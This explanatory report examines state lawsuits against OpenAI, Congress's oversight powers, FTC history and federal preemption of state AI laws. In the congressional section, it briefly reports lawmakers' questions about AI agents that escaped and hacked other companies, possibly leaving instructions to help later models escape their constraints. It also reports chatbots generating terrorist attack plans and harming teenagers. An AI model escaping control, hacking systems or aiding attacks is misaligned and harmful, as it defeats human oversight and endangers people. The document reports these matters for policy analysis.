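This defense matters far more to Florida's injury claims, such as negligence and defective design, than to its other claims, because the injury claims require the state to connect OpenAI's conduct to actual damage. Florida alleges that the harm was foreseeable and that the company's failures were a substantial factor in causing it. The state may be able to prove this for one person whose conversations are still available. It will be much harder to prove for the alleged "cognitive decline" of Florida's teenagers, which could have many other causes.

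To win a penalty for a deceptive statement, by contrast, Florida doesn't have to prove why a particular teenager died. So states that want a result soon should put their deception claims first, even though injury claims involve the worst harm.

### Which court can hear the case?

OpenAI first responded to Florida's lawsuit by moving it to federal court, arguing that it raised federal questions, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Florida had cited COPPA but had expressly said it was not making a federal claim. The state called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and an attempt at delay, according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026).

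In September, Florida won a ruling that sent its suit against OpenAI back to state court. According to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026), the federal court held that state consumer protection claims don't fall under its jurisdiction merely because they rest on a violation of federal law. It also found that the case didn't meet the test for complete preemption, a rare doctrine under which federal law displaces a state claim and turns it into a federal one. This is the main ruling so far in the states' cases against OpenAI, but it doesn't decide whether the company did anything wrong. OpenAI can still argue in state court that federal law overrides parts of the case.

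The eight states that sued in October also filed in their own courts. If OpenAI tries to move their cases to federal court too, they can cite the Florida ruling, although other federal judges don't have to follow it. The attempt still delayed Florida's case. More than three months passed between the complaint and the ruling, and the state asked for its temporary injunction only after the case had returned to state court.

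Altman, who lives in California, may separately dispute whether a Florida court has jurisdiction over him. OpenAI serves millions of people in Florida, so it would have trouble denying a connection with the state. Altman could argue that running a company that does business there doesn't mean he personally does business there. Florida says he personally directed and approved the conduct that harmed its residents. Noam Shazeer, a founder of Character.AI, was still contesting a Florida court's jurisdiction over him in September 2025, nearly a year after Garcia sued. If Altman wins on jurisdiction, Florida couldn't make him pay penalties himself, but an injunction against OpenAI would still bind its officers, including him.

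## What can Congress do about a harmful AI product?

Congress can question an AI company, change the law and push the FTC to act or to hold back, but it can't fine the company for harming its users, order it to fix a product or make it pay a victim. The Constitution forbids statutes that punish a particular person without a trial, and courts have generally assumed that companies have the same protection. Even if the head of the hypothetical chatbot company admitted everything at a hearing, an enforcer or the family would still have to take the company to court.

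### From a letter to contempt

Congress usually starts with a request and adds pressure if the company resists.

| Tool | Who controls it | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | Any member | No legal consequence |
| Hearing | The committee's chair | The committee can go ahead without the witness |
| Subpoena | In the House, usually the chair alone; in the Senate, usually the chair with the senior minority member's consent | The committee can seek contempt or a court order |
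| Criminal contempt | The full House or Senate, then federal prosecutors | A fine and up to a year in prison |

In August 2026, 51 House Democrats signed letters asking OpenAI and Anthropic how their agents had escaped and hacked other companies, as Stanciuc reported in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). They gave OpenAI until August 24 to answer 23 questions, according to Stanciuc's *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (2026). One question was whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints.

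The deadline had no legal force because Democrats were in the minority. Members who don't chair a committee can't open an official investigation or issue a subpoena, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024). Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who led the effort, also asked Speaker Mike Johnson for hearings where the companies' chief executives would testify under oath. Johnson and his fellow Republicans controlled the schedule. He had already met Altman in June and discussed a light-touch framework.

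A letter from a minority-party member can still make it harder for a company to claim later that nobody had raised the risk. A committee chair's letter carries more weight because a subpoena may follow. Lying to a committee investigation can be a federal crime, but the law probably doesn't cover a false answer to a minority member writing alone.

People can decline an invitation to a congressional hearing. OpenAI's Sam Altman declined to attend a Senate subcommittee hearing on "rogue" AI agents on September 30, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the Friday before.

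A subpoena creates a legal duty to appear or hand over documents. In 2023 the Senate Judiciary Committee subpoenaed the heads of Discord, Snap and X to testify about child safety. Discord and X wouldn't accept the subpoenas, so the committee had U.S. marshals deliver them. A company generally can't sue to block a subpoena in advance. It has to refuse to comply and then raise its objections when Congress tries to enforce the subpoena, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026).

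House committees and some Senate committees can also require a deposition, in which staff lawyers question a witness privately. A deposition would be a better way to find out who had read the hypothetical chatbot's test results than a televised hearing at which each member gets five minutes.

If a witness still refuses, the House or Senate can refer the matter to the Justice Department for prosecution. The department claims the right to decide whether to prosecute, so an administration can protect a witness it favors. Even a conviction doesn't necessarily produce the documents. A civil suit is a better way to get them, because a judge can order the company to comply. Each chamber can also arrest and hold a witness itself, but neither has done so since the 1930s.

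Carl Ferrer, the chief executive of Backpage, defied a Senate subpoena in 2015. Investigators linked Backpage, a classified advertising site, to child sex trafficking. The Senate voted 96–0 in March 2016 to enforce the subpoena through a civil suit, and that August a judge ordered Ferrer to comply.

### What a committee can't investigate

A congressional committee can compel answers only if they could help Congress legislate. In *Kilbourn v. Thompson* (1880), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the House, which had jailed a witness for refusing to answer questions about a private real estate partnership. A bankrupt firm with an alleged interest in the partnership owed the government money, and a court was already handling the bankruptcy. The justices held that the House had exercised a power that belonged to the courts.

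An argument based on *Kilbourn* would probably fail, though OpenAI might make one because at least ten states are suing the company. The Supreme Court has since called the ruling's narrow view of congressional power "severely discredited", and in 1929 it held that Congress can gather facts for legislation even if those facts would also be useful in a pending lawsuit.

The U.S. Supreme Court also protected witnesses in *Watkins v. United States* (1957), when it threw out John Watkins's conviction for contempt because a House committee had never made clear what subject its questions concerned. Watkins, a labor organizer, had answered questions about his own dealings with the Communist Party, but wouldn't name past associates who he believed had left the movement. Chief Justice Earl Warren added that Congress has no power "to expose for the sake of exposure".

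In *Trump v. Mazars USA, LLP* (2020), a dispute over President Trump's financial records, the Supreme Court repeated that a congressional subpoena needs a valid legislative purpose and that Congress can't use one for law enforcement. The Court also set a stricter test for subpoenas of a president's personal papers, but an AI company can't rely on that test.

Within these limits, a committee could still investigate the hypothetical company broadly. If it were considering a bill on chatbots for minors, it could demand the staff tests and the emails about the launch. It couldn't try the chief executive for fraud, and it would struggle to justify publishing the teenager's name with the conversations. An executive could invoke the Fifth Amendment and refuse to answer a question if the answer might be incriminating. The company has no such right, which is another reason to ask for documents first.

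### How Congress stopped a children's advertising rule

Congress has more control over the FTC than over the companies the agency regulates. In 1978 the FTC proposed to ban all television advertising to children too young to understand that a commercial is meant to sell them something. For children aged about eight to eleven, it proposed to ban advertising for highly sugared products that posed a risk to their teeth, according to *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children* by Westen (2006), who had run the proceeding for the agency.

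An advertisement for sweets can be accurate, so the FTC could not easily base the rule on deception. It relied mainly on unfairness, which had few legal precedents, as Foote and Mnookin pointed out in *The "Kid-Vid" Crusade* (1980). Broadcasters, advertisers, and food and toy companies fought the plan, and the *Washington Post* accused the agency of trying to become a "national nanny".

Congress let the FTC's funding lapse in the spring of 1980, and the agency briefly closed. Lawmakers then passed the Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980, which barred the FTC from basing its proposed rule on children's advertising, or any substantially similar rule, on unfairness. The law firm Collier Shannon Scott later called the ban "a rare rebuke for a regulatory agency". The FTC abandoned the proposed rule in 1981.

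The same act let Congress veto new FTC rules. By July 1982, the agency had submitted only two final rules for review, according to GAO (1982), Congress's audit agency. Congress vetoed a rule that would have made used-car dealers disclose known defects. The Supreme Court ended such vetoes in 1983, but the ban on the children's advertising rule is still law.

That ban probably wouldn't stop the FTC from writing a rule on how chatbots respond to teenagers in distress. It might stop a rule against showing young children advertisements during a conversation, if the FTC based the rule on unfairness. The agency could still sue over a particular advertisement or base a rule on deception.

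Congress can also encourage enforcement. It sets the FTC's budget, and the Senate confirms the commissioners. A committee can demand the confidential answers that companies gave the FTC for its study of companion chatbots, without waiting for Ferguson's report, because the FTC Act's confidentiality rules don't allow the agency to withhold them from Congress. But Congress can't order the FTC to sue a particular company, and since the *Slaughter* ruling the president can fire a commissioner who defers too much to Congress.

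### What the privacy hearings achieved

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified before Congress for about ten hours over two days in April 2018. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of whom didn't know about it. Reporters had already exposed the main facts. Under questioning, Zuckerberg added that Facebook hadn't told the FTC when it learned of the problem in 2015, because it considered the case closed. He also confirmed that Facebook collected data on people who had never joined. Some of the other exchanges taught the public little, such as when a senator asked how Facebook could make money if users didn't pay and Zuckerberg answered that it ran ads.

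Facebook had restricted apps' access to users' data before Zuckerberg testified. During the week of the hearings, it stopped supporting the campaign against a privacy ballot measure in California. The state's legislature passed a privacy act that June to keep the measure off the ballot. Congress passed no privacy law in response to the hearings. The FTC had confirmed its own investigation two weeks before the hearings, so the hearings deserve little credit for the $5 billion penalty that followed in 2019.

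When Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, testified to a Senate subcommittee in October 2021, she had better evidence than the senators did in 2018. She had copied internal research, including a finding that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook said the figure covered only girls who already had such problems. The *Wall Street Journal* had already reported on the research, but Haugen could explain it under oath and tell senators which other records to ask for.

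Facebook had paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram the week before, after the newspaper's reports. In December, Instagram introduced break reminders the day before its head, Adam Mosseri, was due to testify. Senators drafted the Kids Online Safety Act after these hearings, and the Senate passed it 91–3 in July 2024. The House didn't vote on it before that Congress ended.

Congress also failed twice to pass a comprehensive privacy law. A House committee approved the first bill 53–2 in July 2022. It would have limited the data companies could collect and allowed the FTC to seek penalties for a first violation. It also included extra protections for people under 17, which could have helped the hypothetical teenager. But California's leaders objected that the bill would override their state's law, and Speaker Nancy Pelosi didn't schedule a vote. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the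 Senate's commerce committee, thought the bill's enforcement provisions were too weak.

In 2024 Cantwell agreed on a new bill with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired the House committee. House Republican leaders opposed letting individuals sue. Civil rights groups withdrew their support after the drafters removed protections against discrimination by algorithms. The committee canceled its vote in June, shortly before the meeting was due to start.

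Lawmakers in both years broadly agreed that Americans needed more privacy but disagreed about whether federal law should replace state law and whether individuals should be able to sue. Both questions arise again in AI legislation, especially in the bills to displace state AI laws.

### Hearings on AI products

In August 2025, Reuters published parts of an internal Meta rules document that had allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages. A day later Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Judiciary subcommittee, opened an inquiry and asked for every draft of the rules.

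Two weeks later, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm with teenagers or have romantic conversations with them. By then reporters, senators and 44 attorneys general were pressing the company, so it's hard to know how much Hawley's inquiry contributed.

Garcia and another bereaved parent, Matthew Raine, testified before Hawley's subcommittee on September 16. Raine said ChatGPT had discouraged his 16-year-old son from confiding in his parents before the boy died by suicide. A third parent described her son's self-harm after he used Character.AI. Some of the facts were already public because Raine and Garcia had sued, but the hearing let senators hear about similar problems with two companies' products on the same day.

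Hours before the hearing, OpenAI announced that it would estimate users' ages and apply stricter rules to teenagers. In October, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The bill has not become law, but the day after it was introduced, Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended conversations for minors. Lawsuits and state investigations had also put pressure on the company.

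The hacking incidents of 2026 broadened Congress's interest from children's safety to the control of AI agents. In separate inquiries that September, senators from both parties demanded information from OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

At the hearing Altman missed, Hawley promoted a planned bill to make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told senators that the FTC Act and state injury law could already support civil cases, as Roll Call reported. He thought criminal cases would be harder because some hacking laws require proof of intent, a standard legislators wrote for humans. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, wanted Congress to require embedded evaluations of models while companies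 develop them and use them internally. Two Republican senators worried more about falling behind China.

Later, in October, Hawley and Blumenthal asked Google to explain its research on the risks of AI in schools, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks in Schools* (Keith, 2026).

### Are hearings just theater?

Critics of hearings have a strong case. Zuckerberg's two days of testimony produced no federal privacy law, and the most damaging documents in 2021 and 2025 reached the public through reporters. But companies often announce safeguards just before they have to testify, so a hearing can lead to changes within weeks, much faster than a lawsuit. The company chooses those changes, however, and can reverse them later.

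The Backpage investigation shows what Congress can do when it insists on documents. Records the Senate won in court showed that the company had deleted words suggesting that people in its advertisements were children, then published the edited ads. In January 2017, Backpage closed its adult section within hours of the subcommittee's report. The following year, Congress narrowed Section 230 and let state attorneys general sue over sex trafficking on behalf of their residents. Critics say that law also drove sex workers off sites they had used to screen clients. The law came two and a half years after the subpoena, and the victims got no money from Congress.

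Enforcers can also use congressional testimony as evidence. When a large group of states sued Meta in October 2023, they cited executives' statements to Congress among the claims they called misleading. One was Instagram head Adam Mosseri's statement to senators that he didn't believe research suggested Instagram's products were addictive.

A hearing is most useful when the questioners already have documents, or when an enforcer is ready to follow up on the answers. If the head of the hypothetical chatbot company testified that its tests had found nothing serious, a state that later obtained the tests could compare them with the testimony. If the testimony proved false, the company might argue that speaking to lawmakers isn't advertising, but the false answer would still help show what its leaders knew and tried to hide.

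### Democratic control from January 2027

According to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026), Democrats will take control of both chambers on January 3, 2027, and gain the power to subpoena. Members who could only write letters in August will then control committees. If the present rules continue, almost any House chair will be able to issue a subpoena without Republican consent.

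Most Senate chairs will still need either the senior Republican's agreement or a committee vote. But under the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's current rules, the chair only has to notify the senior minority member. Its investigations subcommittee has a similar rule.

That committee's incoming chair is already preparing hearings on AI, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Senator Vows AI Hearings After Watchdog Gets Platforms to Plan Terrorist Attacks* (2026) reports that the hearings are a response to a GAO report, which found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would all generate detailed plans for potential terrorist attacks. Senators will therefore be able to question the companies about the test results. If Altman declined another invitation, the new chair could compel him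 to attend.

Congress may struggle to fit harm to ordinary users into a crowded agenda. Many of the promises Hendrix and Jackson recorded in late November concern the chipmaker Nvidia and whether officials enforced the limits on its exports. Such an inquiry could take months of staff time without addressing the safety of any chatbot.

Democrats will also need Republican help to change the law. Most bills require 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. His Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute a witness for contempt, so a committee that expects resistance should plan on a civil suit. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) suggests that the midterms could bring both a federal standard for AI and tougher oversight. Tougher oversight is more likely in 2027, because Democrats can start it without Republican votes.

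## Can federal authority stop a state from acting?

Congress can stop the states from regulating AI products, and a federal court can block a state law that conflicts with a federal one. The president and the FTC can't stop the states simply by making an announcement, but they can sue a state, support a company that sues one, or warn companies that obeying a state law may break a federal one. By early December 2026 the administration had done all three, but it had targeted new state laws about AI, not the general consumer protection acts that most of the cases against OpenAI are based on.

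### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. Congress can explicitly override state law in a statute, which is called express preemption. The federal cigarette labeling act, for example, bars states from imposing requirements "based on smoking and health" on the advertising of properly labeled cigarettes.

Field preemption applies when federal regulation of a subject is so complete that states can't add their own. In *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a Michigan law that made interstate gas companies get the state's approval before issuing long-term securities, because Congress had already given a federal agency control over those companies' rates and facilities.

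Under conflict preemption, federal law overrides state law when a company can't obey both. Federal rules required makers of generic drugs to copy the brand-name label, so in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) the Supreme Court threw out state claims that they should have given stronger warnings. A state law can also conflict with federal law by obstructing what Congress or a regulator set out to do. In 2000 the Court blocked a claim that Honda should have fitted a car with an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices.

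### Why the FTC Act leaves room for the states

Section 5 of the FTC Act has no clause preempting state law, as the FTC accepts. Courts have not held that the Act leaves no room for state consumer protection law, according to the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research center that often criticizes regulation. Courts generally presume that Congress did not mean to displace state law on subjects the states have traditionally regulated, including consumer protection.

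In *Kellogg v. Mattox* (1991), a dispute between the cereal maker and Texas's attorney general, a federal trial court described the relationship between the FTC Act and state law as cooperative. TechFreedom reminded the FTC in its March 2026 letter that the agency had encouraged states to pass their own deception laws because the federal government couldn't police every problem.

The FTC has tried to override state law before. In 1989 it adopted a rule against state restrictions on optometrists, such as limits on opening branch offices. A federal appeals court threw out the rule the next year. It reasoned that Section 5 covers persons, partnerships and corporations, and that a state making law is none of these.

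A policy statement has an even weaker claim to displace state law than that rule did, because it only describes how an agency reads a statute. The Supreme Court said in 1986 that an agency can preempt state law only within the authority Congress has given it. An executive order's claim is weaker still. The president can use one to direct the Justice Department to sue Colorado, but not to repeal a Colorado statute.

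Ferguson made a similar point in 2024, when he dissented from a policy statement on franchise contracts and objected to announcing "de facto rules through an ostensibly nonbinding Policy Statement," as TechFreedom pointed out.

### The December 2025 executive order

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order meant to replace differing state AI laws with a national policy. It gave several parts of the government work to do:

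- The Justice Department had to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws by March 11, 2026. It also had to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws.
- The FTC had to explain, by the same date, when Section 5 preempts state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs.
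- White House advisers had to recommend legislation that would preempt state AI laws, but not otherwise lawful state laws on child safety.

The child-safety exception would help the hypothetical chatbot's users, but it applies only to the recommended legislation. The order does not stop the task force from challenging a state's child-safety law in court.

Colorado's AI Act was the only state law the order named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Commerce Department missed the deadline for its list and still had not published it when the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado in April, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026).

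### Colorado and Minnesota in court

Colorado's original AI Act, passed in 2024, required companies that develop or use AI for decisions such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring to take steps against discrimination. Elon Musk's xAI sued on April 9, 2026, before the law took effect, and the Justice Department joined the case on April 24. The department's intervention appears to have been the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the executive order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026).

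The department based its case on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection rather than on the FTC Act. It argued that Colorado was violating that guarantee by compelling and authorizing discrimination based on race, sex and religion, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) objected to an exception for algorithms designed to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination. This kind of argument would be little use against an ordinary deception case, because a ban on lying about a chatbot's safety doesn't treat people differently by race or sex.

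The department did not mention the litigation task force when it joined the suit, but Jenner & Block thought the department could well have intervened because of the president's order.

Colorado's legislature repealed and replaced the law on May 14, before it took effect. The lawsuit may have added to the pressure, but Proskauer reported in April that efforts to amend and delay the law were already under way. The new version takes effect on January 1, 2027. It relies on existing civil rights laws to define discrimination, according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce it, and violations are treated as deceptive trade practices with penalties of up to $20,000 each, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026).

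The Justice Department played a smaller part in xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary pictures of people into nude or sexual ones. xAI sued in July, arguing that the ban violated free speech. On August 18 the department filed a statement of interest, which let it comment without becoming a party. It argued that Minnesota's law reached further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the industry, but it took no position on whether the judge should block the law, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026).

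The first of those points doesn't show that federal law preempts state law. States can usually go further than Congress unless Congress has stopped them, and a company can obey a stricter state rule without breaking the federal one.

Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI a temporary restraining order on July 31, the day before Minnesota's AI nudification law took effect, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). On September 4 he also refused a longer-lasting injunction. He found that xAI had not shown immediate and irreparable harm and left the free-speech question open, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026).

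Minnesota can therefore seek fines of $500,000 per violation while the case continues, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce antinudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). xAI still has a serious argument that the law can hold a company liable for an image it neither knew about nor intended. Frank acknowledged that the constitutional issues were complex.

In November the Justice Department, which already had a task force to challenge state AI laws, created another to police the misuse of AI. The new task force will coordinate the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

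### The FTC's argument about Colorado

The FTC published its proposed statement on AI accuracy on July 1, 2026, almost four months late. Tech Policy Press reported that some observers had assumed the FTC had dropped the idea because Colorado had replaced its law. The FTC announced that both commissioners voted to seek comments on the proposal.

Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) sets out the agency's reasoning, which runs as follows:

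1. AI companies tell customers, directly or by implication, that their systems try to produce the best output that technology and resources allow.
2. A company therefore deceives its customers if it secretly steers the output toward a goal they did not ask for and would not expect.
3. Colorado's revised act may make a developer liable for discrimination that results from a customer's use of its product, so the developer has a reason to alter the outputs.
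4. If the developer hides the change from its customers, it breaks Section 5, and obeying a state law is no defense.
5. A state law that requires a company to deceive its customers conflicts with Section 5, so federal law preempts it.

Suppose an employer asks an AI tool to pick the 50 best candidates from 1,000 applications. The developer has adjusted the tool because it kept marking down older applicants. The FTC could argue that the employer asked for the best candidates but got a list shaped by a goal nobody had mentioned.

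The weak point is the move from the fourth step to the fifth. Colorado's law may tempt the developer to keep quiet about the adjustment, but the FTC has not shown that the law requires silence. The developer can obey both laws by telling the employer what it changed and why, and a clear notice isn't hard to write. According to a summary reprinted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC accepts that truthful disclosure may prevent deception.

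ICLE's criticism carries particular weight because ICLE agrees with the FTC that a national AI framework may work better than a patchwork of state rules. Yet ICLE knew of no state AI law that made it impossible to comply with the FTC Act too. It suggested that the FTC may only have meant that following a state law does not excuse deceiving customers. That narrower point is sound, and it leaves the state law in force.

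### Objections to the accuracy theory

The attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia dispute an earlier step in the argument. They wrote in a joint comment that AI outputs are never neutral, because developers choose the training data and then adjust the model (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026). Developers also try to stop their models from helping people build weapons of mass destruction. The attorneys general say people expect products to comply with the law, so a change made to prevent discrimination needn't surprise anyone.

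They go too far in saying that such changes never reduce accuracy. If the hiring tool marked down older people who would have done the job well, correcting it makes the ranking more accurate. But if a developer forced the tool to select equal shares of every group, the ranking might predict job performance less well. The effect on accuracy depends on the tool and the adjustment, and the FTC has offered no evidence that Colorado's law requires a harmful adjustment.

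TechFreedom objects that the FTC should not judge most chatbot answers for bias. The First Amendment gives the government more room to regulate advertising than other speech, and Szóka and colleagues argue that an AI service's answers usually are not advertising. They point out that the FTC never policed encyclopedias for objectivity. In 2004, its chairman declined to act against Fox News over the slogan "Fair and Balanced" because the agency would have had to judge the news itself.

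If Szóka and colleagues are right, Section 5 doesn't cover most biased answers, so there is often no federal duty for a state law to conflict with. The comparison with encyclopedias fits a chatbot answering questions about history better than it fits a hiring tool, which an employer buys to perform a service. It also gives the hypothetical chatbot company little help, because Szóka and colleagues accept that the FTC can challenge advertising claims about health that it can check objectively, and the company's own tests contradicted its safety slogan.

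ICLE also doubts the FTC's starting point. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google warn users that their chatbots make mistakes, and ICLE found that none of the major companies' policies it reviewed promised perfect accuracy or complete neutrality. The FTC could answer that admitting to mistakes is different from admitting to deliberate steering. The agency says hallucinations caused by technical limits don't violate Section 5 by themselves.

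The FTC's best remaining argument is that Colorado's law is an obstacle to Section 5 even if companies can obey both. Arnold & Porter suggests the agency could argue that the law makes secret distortion more likely by pushing developers into changes that are hard to explain fully. The FTC would then not have to prove that the law requires deception. But many ordinary laws give businesses a reason to hide things. A fine for selling spoiled meat gives a butcher a reason to lie about a bad batch, and nobody thinks the fine conflicts with the federal ban on deception. Judges have also become more skeptical of preemption based on a statute's broad purpose, according to ICLE.

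The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) does not appear to be final. At the end of August, its Federal Register entry still described it as proposed and gave no effective date, and no final version seems to have followed. A month after the FTC published the draft, Colorado's attorney general went ahead and proposed rules for the state's revised act.

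The draft could still influence companies. A developer that changed its model to satisfy Colorado might face an FTC investigation, and one that refused might face a suit from Colorado. TechFreedom thinks the White House expects states to give way without a court ruling. A final statement would let the FTC pressure Colorado without having to defend its theory against the state in court.

None of this would help the hypothetical company against a state's ordinary deception claim. A state that sues over the slogan "safe for teenagers" is asking for truthful advertising, which Section 5 also requires.

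### The case for one national rule

There is a good argument for national rules, even if the FTC can't impose them by itself. A chatbot maker usually offers the same model everywhere. If one large state demands a change, the company may find it cheaper to make the change nationwide. That state's legislators then affect people in the other 49 states, who can't vote them out.

Complying with many state laws also costs small companies a larger share of their revenue. If legal review and reporting cost $50,000 a year for each state, the total for all 50 would be $2.5 million. The hypothetical company, with annual revenue of $10 billion, takes in that much in a little over two hours. A start-up with annual revenue of $5 million would have to spend half its revenue.

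This is an argument for Congress to pass a national standard. It is a much weaker argument for blocking state laws before Congress does so, because that would leave every state without rules. A national standard also does not require a single enforcer. For example, COPPA sets national rules on children's data, and states can enforce them in federal court.

General bans on deception also create less of a patchwork problem than detailed AI laws do. A company may have to track several states' definitions of a companion chatbot or their schedules for break reminders, but it can follow the same policy of not lying about its safety tests in every state.

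### What Congress might block

In May 2025 the House passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI. The Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove the ban. Newer proposals are narrower, but their effect on a consumer protection suit depends heavily on a few words in their text.

Whether a federal law blocks a state's general consumer protection act can depend on the federal law's wording. Congress had barred states from enforcing laws "relating to" airline rates, and in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992) the Supreme Court held that this stopped attorneys general from using their general consumer protection acts against misleading fare advertisements. In *Altria v. Good* (2008), smokers sued under Maine's general act over advertisements for "light" cigarettes. The Court let the suit continue because it relied on a duty not to deceive,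 which was not one of the requirements "based on smoking and health" that Congress had barred states from imposing on cigarette advertising.

A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models." It would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The word "targeting" makes the draft more like the cigarette law than the airline law. A general consumer protection act doesn't target AI, so a suit over the safety slogan would probably survive. A suit over the unsecured database would probably survive too, because that suit has nothing to do with developing a model.

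A claim about unfair design would be easier to challenge. If a state argued that a company had tested its model too little before release, the company could reply that the state was using a general law to regulate development. The requests by Florida and Arkansas for orders halting development or testing would be the easiest to challenge, because those orders would directly restrict work that the draft reserves for federal law.

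Revisions in November would instead keep stronger state laws, so the federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed. A general state act should normally survive, but its wording is so broad that a company might dispute whether it is "stronger" than a specific federal rule. For example, if a chatbot had passed every federally required test, the company could argue that the state had no stricter test for it to fail.

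Congress could also adopt the proposal described earlier, which would let states enforce only Section 5 and let the FTC take over their cases.

| Approach | Suit over the slogan "safe for teenagers" | State order to stop developing a model |
|---|---|---|
| Block laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years | Probably survives | Probably blocked |
| Keep stronger state laws | Should survive | Depends on the state law and the court |
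| Let states enforce only Section 5 | State must sue under federal law, and the FTC could take over | Only if a federal judge grants it |

Drafters could remove much of the doubt by naming the general laws they want to preserve. For example, the comprehensive privacy bill that a House committee approved in 2022 would have displaced many state privacy laws but expressly kept consumer protection laws of general applicability. Any AI bill that the present Congress does not pass before January 3, 2027 will have to start again in the next Congress.

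### Does one authority's settlement bind another?

A settlement normally binds only the parties that sign it. If the hypothetical company signed an FTC consent order over its slogan, Texas could still sue over the same slogan, because it would be enforcing its own law and would not have signed the order. Under the FTC Act, the consumer refunds and damages available through Section 19 are in addition to remedies under state law. A settlement with Texas would not stop the FTC or New York either. Congress can go further than any of them by passing a law that requires more than the company has promised.

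Federal authority can stop a state from acting only in narrow cases. While an FTC suit under COPPA is pending, a state must wait to bring its own COPPA suit, but it can still sue under its consumer protection act.

Courts also try to prevent people from collecting twice for the same loss. IntelliGender, which sold a home test that it said could predict a baby's sex, settled a nationwide class action by customers who said the test didn't work. California then sued the company, and in 2014 a federal appeals court let the state seek civil penalties and an injunction, but not restitution for customers covered by the class settlement. If the hypothetical company had refunded its subscribers through a private settlement, a state might lose its claim to their refunds but could still seek a penalty and changes to the chatbot.

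An FTC order can sometimes limit a state in a way that a policy statement can't. In a 1990 dispute between General Motors and New York, a federal appeals court accepted that an FTC consent order can preempt a state law that conflicts with it. If an FTC order required the chatbot company to keep its conversation records for five years so that an assessor could check them, and a Texas judge then ordered the company to delete the same records, it couldn't obey both. The company would have a strong argument that the federal order overrides the state one. An FTC order that only banned the slogan would not conflict in this way with a state order to redesign the chatbot.

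A company can reduce the risk of repeated suits by negotiating with several authorities together. Each authority that signs gives up the claims listed in the agreement, but the others can still sue. A judge in a later case may take earlier payments into account when setting a penalty.

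## Did the FTC's privacy and security orders change companies' conduct?

The FTC's privacy and security orders made companies appoint privacy staff, write down procedures and pay outsiders to assess them. They were much less reliable at stopping companies from misusing data again. Google, Twitter and Facebook came under orders in 2011 and 2012, and all three later paid penalties to settle charges that they had violated those orders. These failures matter for AI products because an order against a chatbot maker would probably reuse much of the same wording.

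### The standard order

Google's order of October 2011 shows the usual terms. The year before, Google had added a social network called Buzz to its Gmail service. The FTC alleged that some people who declined to join ended up in it anyway, and that Buzz could reveal whom they emailed most. Google settled and accepted four main duties:

- It must not misrepresent how it handles personal information.
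- It must run a written privacy program, with a named person in charge, staff training and a process for identifying risks.
- It must hire an independent professional to assess that program every two years.
- It must keep records and tell the FTC about changes in the company that could affect compliance.

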